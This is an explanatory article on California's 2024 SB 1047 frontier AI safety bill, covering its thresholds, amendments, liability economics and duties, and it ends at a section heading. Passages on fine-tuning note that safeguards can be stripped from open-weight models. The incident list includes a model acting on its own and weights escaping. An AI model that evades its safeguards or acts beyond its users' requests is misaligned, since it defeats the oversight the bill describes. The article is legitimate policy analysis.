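# California's SB 1047: an AI safety bill its author called light-touch and its opponents called heavy regulation

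## What SB 1047 was and the kinds of regulation it chose between

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In its final form, the bill applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million, and to some models that other developers might build from them. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and hire outside auditors. The state Attorney General could have sued developers who violated these requirements.

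People who read the bill disagreed about how much regulation it contained. Wiener called it a "light-touch, basic safety bill". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its requirements as "not onerous" in an analysis for a June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had already objected that the bill would impose significant costs on responsible developers and still miss small, malicious models. Its letter appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The two sides disagreed partly about facts, such as the cost of compliance, and partly because "light" has more than one meaning. A rule can be light because it reaches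 few firms or because it lets those firms decide how to comply, and it may well be light in one sense and heavy in the other.

### Frontier models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples. A model's behavior depends on its weights, a vast set of numbers. The developer trains the model by running text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

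The bill also had rules for operators of large computing clusters. The smallest cluster that met its definition could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, it would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

Wiener counted operations because the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to require testing of models trained with ten times as many. The Chamber of Commerce coalition replied that the number would be obsolete within a year and that size is a poor guide to danger. The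 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded much of this. It wrote that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and that a model at 10^25, the European Union's comparable threshold, might one day be capable of catastrophe.

Much of the later dispute was about two more terms. The first, fine-tuning, means adjusting the weights of a finished model by training it on additional data. It can be very cheap. The Assembly committee cited leaked (and possibly unreliable) specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It compared this with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behavior. Those examples amount to perhaps 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. Someone with a tiny fraction of the original developer's budget might therefore turn a safe model into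 an unsafe one.

The other term is open weights, which means that the developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model instead keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access to the answers. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, which the committee counted as a gain in transparency, but they can also fine-tune it or strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Any rule that holds a developer responsible for later versions of its model will therefore burden open release more than closed release. The committee tried to ease one such concern by stressing that the bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control.

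### Four ways to regulate a risky activity

Licensing makes an activity illegal until a public body permits it. For example, a teenager may not drive alone before passing the state's test. Detailed standards let anyone do the work but specify how, as an electrical code does when it sets the thickness of the wire behind a kitchen wall. Disclosure rules require a firm to publish facts about its product, such as the calories in a box of cereal, but don't restrict the product itself. Liability applies only after someone gets hurt. A shopkeeper who leaves ice on the front steps has to pay a customer who slips, which gives shopkeepers a reason to salt their steps.

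California already had the last of these. Its Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and the rule does not exempt AI developers. A person injured through the careless release of a model could have sued in 2024 without a new statute, though they might not have won.

SB 1047 combined several kinds of regulation. The developer's safety plan was a mix of self-regulation and disclosure, the duty of reasonable care came from liability law, and the audits and state guidance were closer to standards. The Assembly committee said the bill did not create a licensing regime, and in the ordinary sense it did not, because no public body had to approve a model. But the version before that committee would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Lacking that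 certificate would have stopped a developer just as lacking a license would. The bill also contained a subsidy of sorts, a public computing cluster called CalCompute for startups, researchers and community groups, which Wiener presented as a way to help the industry grow.

### When liability works and when it fails

Economists tend to see liability as the most market-friendly of the four tools because the firm chooses its own precautions and bears the cost if they prove inadequate. No official has to know how to make the product safe. The standard treatment is by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, named four things that decide between liability and regulation:

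- whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm they might do;
- whether they would actually face a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to administer.

The first factor usually favors liability, since firms tend to know their own operations best. The last usually does too, because courts and lawyers cost money only when harm has occurred, while inspectors cost money every year. The second and third favor regulation. Shavell thought existing law roughly followed this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

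Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), makes the reasoning easier to check. A firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the firm faces the same total cost as society, so it chooses the best level of care without being told to.

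Now suppose that the firm has assets y and that victims sue with probability q. The firm will minimize x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. It behaves as if the harm were only q · min(h, y). A firm with $10 billion in assets that could cause $40 billion of harm and has an even chance of being sued will take the precautions appropriate to a $5 billion accident. If the possible harm rises to $400 billion, its precautions do not change, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

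This last feature makes catastrophes hard to handle through liability. A company the size of Google could pay a $500 million judgment, the smallest amount of damage that the bill treated as a critical harm, but no company could pay for an engineered pandemic. A startup that had spent most of its capital on one training run might be unable to pay even $500 million. The company responsible might also never be sued. Shavell's examples of harms that go unpunished are health and environmental ones, where the source is hard to trace or the damage is widely spread. Proving that a particular model made a particular weapon possible could be at least as hard as tracing those harms.

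Regulation has a different defect in the model. The regulator cannot observe each firm's h, so it sets one standard, suited to a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little. Regulation does better than liability when firms resemble one another or when q or y is low, and worse otherwise. Shavell found that using both is best in the intermediate cases. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to exceed it. But if suits are unlikely enough, or assets small enough, liability adds nothing to regulation.

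Shavell's basic model fits frontier AI imperfectly. It assumes that firms know the harm they could do and that the regulator knows the average across firms. Neither assumption is reliable for AI models that nobody has built yet. Wiener argued for testing because nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without looking. That is a reason to make developers investigate, which differs from making them pay for harm or telling them what to build.

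Shavell's model assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm and victims sue, however careful it was. The bill's standard of reasonable care is instead that of negligence, under which a firm pays only if its precautions fell short. Negligence works somewhat better when a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm, because the firm can escape liability entirely by meeting the standard, and will often find that worth the expense unless its assets are far smaller than the harm. But a court must then decide which precautions would have been adequate, and it may know no more about AI safety than a regulator does. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argued that when courts make errors, litigation becomes unpredictable and discourages firms from entering a market or innovating. They proposed setting safety standards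 in advance and letting compliance reduce a firm's penalties or, in some situations, shield it from liability altogether. On their account, a business may reasonably prefer a clear rule to a vague duty, so liability may not always be the lighter burden.

### What the bill built on

Several developers had already written safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework each described tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that would follow if the tests found any. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to publish such frameworks. Companies could revise any of these promises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The committee opened its analysis with a June 2024 letter in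 which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that those companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. For companies that were keeping their promises, the bill would add little burden apart from penalties, which were an important addition. The burden would be larger if companies were not keeping their promises, but that would also strengthen the case for the bill.

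SB 1047 took its threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies developing very large models to report regularly to federal agencies. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the two thresholds were the same. Wiener said he had drawn heavily on the order and was acting because Congress had passed no comparable law. He had raised the subject in September 2023 with SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, an "intent bill" that set out the direction of future legislation without creating duties.

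In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are the outside organizations that promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. The Action Fund is the political affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. When the bill was before the Assembly in June 2024, its opponents included the Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

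| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| April 2 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears the bill |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| June 18 | The Assembly privacy committee hears it and considers amendments |
| August 15 | Wiener makes major amendments after advice from industry |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate approves the Assembly's version, 30–9 |
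| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although amendments that month had removed the planned state oversight division and softened the standard that developers had to meet.

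## How the text changed between February and September 2024

The California Legislature amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) ten times, five in the Senate between March 20 and May 16 and five in the Assembly between June 5 and August 22, so people who disagreed about the bill were often reading different versions. The final version's central standard, reasonable care, first appeared in August. In the spring, the bill relied on developers to certify under penalty of perjury that their models lacked certain dangerous abilities, and on a state office to issue guidance that developers had to follow.

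### The positive safety determination

The April 8 version of the bill centered on the term "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what other people might later do to the model, such as fine-tuning it, removing its safeguards or connecting it to other software.

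Before training a model above the compute threshold, a developer had to consider whether it could determine that the model would lack hazardous capabilities. It could make this positive determination at that point if it expected the model to be no more capable than a smaller model that plainly lacked such capabilities, or than another model that already had a positive determination. The developer would then certify its conclusion and reasons to the state's Frontier Model Division, and most of the bill's duties would no longer apply to that model. But a determination did not protect a developer that had ignored a foreseeable risk, such as a risk that another developer of a comparable model had already identified.

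Frontier companies could seldom have used this shortcut, because they train new models to surpass the old ones. Before training, they would have had to secure the model's weights, make sure they could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. After training, the company would test the model and could make the determination then if the results allowed it. Otherwise, it could still release the model with safeguards if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it would have to file a certification every year.

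By May 16, when the Senate last amended the bill before passing it, a "limited duty exemption" had replaced the determination. The new name was more accurate, because a developer that qualified had fewer duties. The procedure was much the same, except that developers could now choose whether to claim the exemption, whereas in April they had been required to consider the determination. The June 5 version also relaxed the test. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

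The exemption lasted only a few more weeks. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that developers had to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train the model until they knew. This misread the bill, which had a separate list of duties for developers who trained without the exemption. The Chamber had a stronger objection when it doubted that anyone could assess a model that did not yet exist, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing. The committee also thought it made little sense to regulate models above a certain size as inherently risky and then exempt some of them. Its amendments, considered on June 18, removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the risks.

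In April the perjury clause applied only to the certification that a developer filed before training. By June 5 it also applied to the post-testing and annual certifications, so the threat of criminal prosecution grew while other parts of the bill were softened. The committee's amendments left two sworn filings, one within 30 days of a model's first release and one each year. Perjury normally requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have counted as perjury. The April text also treated a developer that made a good-faith error before training as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it had met the other requirements. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed the meaning of perjury among four points on which opponents had made false claims.

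### The Frontier Model Division and the charge of licensing

The April text placed the Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent it their certifications and safety protocols, and reported safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The Division would have published summaries of the annual certifications and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could have charged fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of running the office. Its smaller jobs would have included drafting model jury instructions and advising on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency.

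The Frontier Model Division's main power was to issue guidance. A developer without a positive safety determination had to "implement all covered guidance", and a developer seeking one had to incorporate the same guidance into its reasoning. Covered guidance included the Division's own guidance, applicable guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and standards from outside bodies. It also included industry best practices, which could include the precautions of any developer with a comparable model. On a literal reading, if one company adopted an expensive new safety test, its rivals might have had to adopt it too. The Division could also set further criteria for the protocols.

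Developers certified themselves, so this was not licensing. A company could start training once it had filed its certification, and the text gave the Division no power to reject the filing and no waiting period to study it. The Division could not issue fines either. If it believed a company had broken the rules, it could only advise the Attorney General, who would have to go to court.

The term "self-certification" understates how strict the arrangement was. Developers would have certified that they had followed rules, but the Division, a state office, would have written many of those rules. Its guidance had to be "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks", which left it to decide how much risk was unreasonable. It might have required tests that few companies could pass. A company that trained its model anyway could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing it, excluding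 labor, even if the model had harmed nobody. Critics who called this a licensing regime were wrong, because the state would have set detailed standards and enforced them after the fact, but they had reason to worry about how much discretion the Division would have.

### June and July: fewer models, firmer duties

The June 5 amendments changed which models the bill covered. The April definition had included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Because developers keep getting more performance from the same compute, the performance test would have covered cheaper and cheaper models over time. The June text removed that test, kept the 10^26 threshold, and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted both requirements in its July 19 summary of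 the bill, and both remained in the final text.

A training run of 10^26 operations reaches the cost test's $100 million threshold when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million, and the bill would not apply until a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the April text, the range of covered models would have expanded as the technology improved, but after June 5 it would have shrunk as computing became cheaper, apart from a small adjustment for inflation.

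The amendments limited how much a developer could fine-tune another company's model before becoming responsible for it. In the April text, a modified copy remained a "derivative" however much someone else had changed it, and most of the duties stayed with the original developer. Brookings counted this among the bill's real problems, since even under the May 16 version a developer could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking on the liability. Under the June 5 text, a model became a new one if fine-tuning it took more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. The Assembly committee then replaced that percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two limits are close, at 25 and 30 percent of the original compute. For a model trained with ten times as much, the fixed limit is only 3 percent, so responsibility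 would have passed to the new developer much sooner.

The shutdown requirement also became narrower in stages. In April, a full shutdown meant stopping all copies and derivatives on computers controlled by "a person", without specifying which person. The June 5 text limited this to computers controlled by the developer or the operators of computing clusters, and excluded models that people had obtained under a standard license. Later that month, the committee simplified the rule so that it applied only to derivatives "controlled by a developer". The final version extended the same limit to the covered model itself.

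Most of the committee's other amendments made the bill stricter. The committee closed a loophole it had found in the June 5 text, which let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware, call the copy a derivative and escape most of the requirements. The text also required developers only to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which arguably meant just trying not to, so the committee changed this to a prohibition. It replaced hazardous capabilities with the risk of causing or enabling critical harm, so that the likelihood of a harm now mattered as well as the model's ability to produce it. It also removed the test of whether a harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that under this test the bill might not cover a robot that stabbed many people, because its maker could have stabbed them just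 as easily without it.

The Assembly amended the text on June 20 and again on July 3. Developers now had to "consider" the Frontier Model Division's guidance rather than implement it. This removed much of the discretion that had made the April version look like heavy regulation, two months before the Division itself was dropped from the bill. But the Division would now accredit the auditors whose certificates developers would need from 2028, and it would update the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. The certificate requirement brought the June version closer to licensing than the April version had been. The committee recognized that the Division could now decide both whom the bill covered and how strictly to apply it, so it put the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models.

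### The August 15 package

Wiener announced his last major amendments on August 15, some of which Anthropic had requested. He conceded that nobody had got everything they asked for, but said the changes "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the fullest account of the package. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, so his description is not neutral, but readers can compare it with the text that the California Legislature sent to the governor.

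The package replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. The earlier phrase described a result, since the protocol had to give grounds for confidence that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. With the new phrase, courts would instead judge the developer's conduct by the ordinary standard of negligence and a short list of factors. The difference would matter most when a model turned out to be dangerous in a way nobody could have foreseen. But the change was smaller than it may sound, because since June 5 the bill had defined reasonable assurance as something less than practical certainty.

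The amended bill also dropped the perjury clause and instead required developers to send the Attorney General a signed "statement of compliance". It now created no new criminal liability, and false statements would fall under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.

Civil penalties became narrower. In Calvin's words, developers would face them "only for violations that actually cause harm or imminent risk", though the final text still allowed penalties without any harm for retaliating against whistleblowers and for certain violations by auditors and operators of computing clusters. Earlier versions had allowed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only after harm or an imminent threat, and had named deletion of the model as one possible order. The final text dropped both the condition and the mention of deletion. Courts would apply California's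 usual rules, which according to Calvin require a threat of irreparable injury. They could also grant "any other relief" they considered appropriate, so an order to shut a model down probably remained possible.

Several changes helped people who build on other companies' models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would not become a developer under the bill unless the work cost more than $10 million. Earlier fine-tuning by others would not count toward that figure, and no agency could lower it. Read literally, the final definition of a covered model derivative left out most copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This may have been a drafting error, since a developer's protocol still had to address the risks of later fine-tuning. It might not have mattered much in court, because the original developer could still be responsible for a harm that its own model had materially enabled.

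Wiener also removed a requirement, in the bill since the spring, that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. Developers no longer had to specify their exact safety tests before training and could record them before release, since testing often changes as people learn more about a model. Contractors' employees could use the developer's internal whistleblowing process, so contractors did not have to set up their own. The package made clear that a developer would not be responsible if a criminal misused its model but could have done the same damage as easily without it.

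Other amendments added to the burden. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, instead of sending them only to the Division. The state would write binding rules for auditors, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face civil penalties. The exception for publicly accessible information now covered only information that an ordinary person could access. If a model combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, the developer could not defend itself by saying that experts might have found the papers on their own.

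| Provision | Spring text (April 8) | June–July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same |
| Central safety test | Positive safety determination, or a protocol giving reasonable assurance | Protocol giving reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Filings under penalty of perjury | Certification before training | Certifications after first release and every year | None |
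| State guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | No limit set | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Full shutdown | All copies in the control of "a person" | Derivatives limited to those the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
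| Outside audits | No certificate required | Certificate required before release from 2028 (June version) | Annual audit from 2026, no certificate required |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member Board | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member Board |

### What remained of the state's oversight

The most widely reported change in August was the elimination of the Frontier Model Division. The filing fees and the accreditation of auditors were also dropped. Developers would send their statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. But three of the Division's functions moved to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the agency would issue regulations updating the compute thresholds, binding rules for audits, and guidance on preventing critical harm. The Board of Frontier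 Models would have to approve all of these before they took effect.

The Board grew from five members to nine. The governor would appoint five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Assembly Speaker would choose two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, so the industry member would have had to come from a firm without covered models or give up any stake in a firm that had them.

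Wiener dropped the dedicated office but kept a state body with power to make rules, and enlarged its board. Developers had to consider the body's guidance but did not have to follow it. The body could change the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold the European Union uses, costs $10 million. At that price, lowering California's threshold to the EU level would not have brought any more models under the bill. The body could have released models by raising the threshold, but it could have added models only if computing had become more expensive.

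The agency's authority over audits was more substantial. From 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor each year, whereas the June version had not required audits until 2028. Auditors would have had to follow the agency's rules, and those who deliberately or recklessly broke them could have faced penalties of up to $10 million for related violations. An unfavorable audit alone would not have kept a model off the market, because the final text no longer required an auditor's certificate for release.

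## What the final bill required and how its liability worked

Nearly every duty in the final bill was a duty to prevent "critical harm", so the reach of the bill depended on that definition. The text that the California Legislature sent to the governor listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
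- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill required that a covered model or a derivative had caused or materially enabled the harm, but it did not define "materially enabled" or "mass casualties". In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, took "materially enabled" to mean a contribution large enough to matter to the outcome. On that reading, a model would have materially enabled a blackout if a gang used its step-by-step instructions to black out a city, but not if the gang used it only to correct the spelling in a ransom note.

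The definition had three exclusions. First, a harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in a source other than a covered model, such as a poison recipe in a library book. Second, it did not count if someone combined the model with other software and the model did not materially increase that software's ability to do damage. Third, it did not count unless the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. Because storage was included, a company that guarded its weights carelessly might have been liable for harm a thief caused with them.

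### Before training

Suppose a company plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing, both double the bill's minimum. Before training began, the company would have had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. Reasonable protections were enough, but they had to suit the risks, including attacks by skilled and well-funded adversaries. The company would also have had to be able to promptly stop the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. When shutting the model down, it would have had to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

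The company would also have had to write its safety and security protocol. The bill left the choice of tests and safeguards to the company but fixed the subjects that the protocol had to cover, including:

- how the company would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- how those tests allowed for later changes, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards;
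- how they dealt with the possibility that someone might use the model to build another dangerous one;
- when the company would shut the model down;
- how the company could change the protocol.

The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The company had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish any material change within 30 days. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version, which the public could not obtain through a records request.

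The bill required a company to write and follow a safety protocol, and also to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. Following an undemanding protocol would not satisfy the bill. The catch-all requirement for other measures made the bill more flexible and less predictable, because a company could not be sure in advance that it had done enough.

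### Before and after release

Once the model existed, the company could have kept training and testing it freely. Before using it for anything else, even internally to write billing software, or releasing it to the public, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable.

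The bill did not settle which version of a model to test. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product may show only that the refusals work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies should disclose results both with and without such safeguards, and noted that SB 1047 did not explicitly require this, although later state guidance might have. The bill's protocol rules would have partly addressed this, because tests had to consider modifications to the model, including the removal of safeguards. A company that planned to publish its model's weights could hardly have ignored how the model would behave without its refusals.

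If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the company could not release the model or use it outside training and testing. Unlike many other duties, this ban did not mention reasonable care. Read strictly, it applied even to a company that had tested carefully and missed the risk, although a court might well have judged the risk by what the company could have known at the time.

The company would have had to send the Attorney General its statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and another every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the signing officer had verified compliance. Starting in 2026, the company would also have needed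 an annual audit that listed any violations and assessed its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to do their jobs.

The company had 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

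- a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorized access to the weights, or the weights escaped;
- important safety controls failed;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The company would have had to report a theft of the weights even if its security had been excellent and the thief had not yet used them.

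### Employees and computing clusters

The bill prohibited developers and their contractors from preventing employees from reporting evidence of a violation to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from punishing them for doing so. Engineers who ran a test could know of a bad result that their company had concealed from its auditor. Employees could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small for the bill to cover, even if their employer had broken no law. The same protections applied to corporate officers and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

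Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update each complainant monthly, and share complaints quarterly with officers and directors whom the complaint did not implicate. An employee whose employer broke the whistleblower rules could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order. The bill gave private parties no other right to go to court.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, much as a bank checks new ones. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to have procedures for recording the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment, and for assessing whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing power, keep the records for seven years, and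 be able to shut down the customer's machines. It did not have to refuse anyone or verify that a customer was obeying the bill. The penalty was up to $50,000 for a first violation, about 0.05 percent of the price of a $100 million training run, and up to $100,000 for each later one. Penalties for related violations were capped at $10 million in total.

### How a court would judge reasonable care

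Negligence law asks whether someone took the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. It does not require a company to prevent every accident or to prove that its product is safe. The bill listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had met this standard:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
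- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm.

These considerations were all "relevant but not conclusive". A company might have been negligent even if it perfectly followed a poor protocol, and might not have been if it had a sensible reason for departing from a good one.

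Comparison with other developers would have made it harder to fault a company for omitting a test that none of its rivals ran, and easier if all of them ran it. But rivals' carelessness would not have been a reliable defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found fault with a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly did without one. The court weighed the cost of a radio against the value of the cargo lost without it.

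Lawyers often express this comparison through the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of a loss without it, and L the size of that loss. If the precaution would eliminate the risk, leaving it out is negligent when B is less than P × L. For example, a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss is an expected loss of $5 million, so a $2 million precaution that eliminated the risk would be worth taking. If the precaution only lowered the chance to 0.7 percent, it would save $1.5 million in expected losses, and a reasonable company could decline to spend the $2 million.

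The Hand formula illustrates how negligence works, but the bill contained no formula. A court would have looked at the four considerations and anything else it found relevant. It would also have had trouble putting numbers into the Hand formula. If a pandemic would cost $500 billion, the same $2 million precaution is worth taking whenever it removes a risk greater than one in 250,000, and nobody can estimate the danger of an untested model that precisely. Courts might therefore have paid more attention to how seriously a company had investigated the risk than to whether it had estimated the probability correctly.

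### What the Attorney General could win in court

Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's provisions on developers' safety duties, and the remedies depended on what had happened. The Attorney General could seek an injunction for any violation, subject to the courts' ordinary rules for such orders. If an audit showed that the company in the example had skipped a test its protocol required, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the test before anyone suffered harm. This was the pre-harm enforcement that remained after the August amendments. An article posted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrongly stated that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction only after an event.

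To win a penalty set as a percentage of training costs, the Attorney General would have had to show that a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that it posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a violation that led to one injury could have qualified, although thezvi described the fines as applying to critical harms. Filing a statement of compliance a week late would not normally have led to a percentage penalty, because it would have harmed nobody.

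The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for a later violation at 30 percent. Salaries and the cost of data did not count. The company in the example had used $200 million of computing power, so it could have paid at most $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The bill did not explain how to count violations when one careless release broke several rules at once, which could have greatly changed the total.

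The Attorney General could also seek damages, which had no such cap. If the company's violation caused $500 million of damage, the company might have had to pay that amount and legal fees on top of the $20 million penalty. Punitive damages were also possible, but California law reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud.

Most of the bill's deterrent effect would have come from damages. Suppose the company in the earlier example could save $2 million by omitting the precaution, but doing so created a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss. If the company faced only the $20 million penalty, its expected cost would be $200,000, so taking the risk would save money. With damages added, its expected cost would be 1 percent of $520 million, or $5.2 million, and the precaution would be cheaper. This assumes that the Attorney General would always win and the company could always pay, the two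 conditions that Shavell thought most likely to fail when harms are very large.

The bill dealt with part of this problem. A company could not use its terms of service to pass its liability to customers. If it had purposely and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, and this would prevent recovery, a court could make its affiliates pay too. A rich parent company would therefore have had trouble avoiding liability through a subsidiary that owned little except a model. But these rules would not have helped if the whole corporate group had too little money to cover the loss.

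The bill also left existing law in force, so victims could still have brought their own negligence suits. It would have given them new evidence, because they could have compared a company's conduct with its published protocol and audit reports. A company that skipped a sensible precaution it had written down would have been easier to sue than one that had written nothing down.

### Who would answer for a fine-tuned copy

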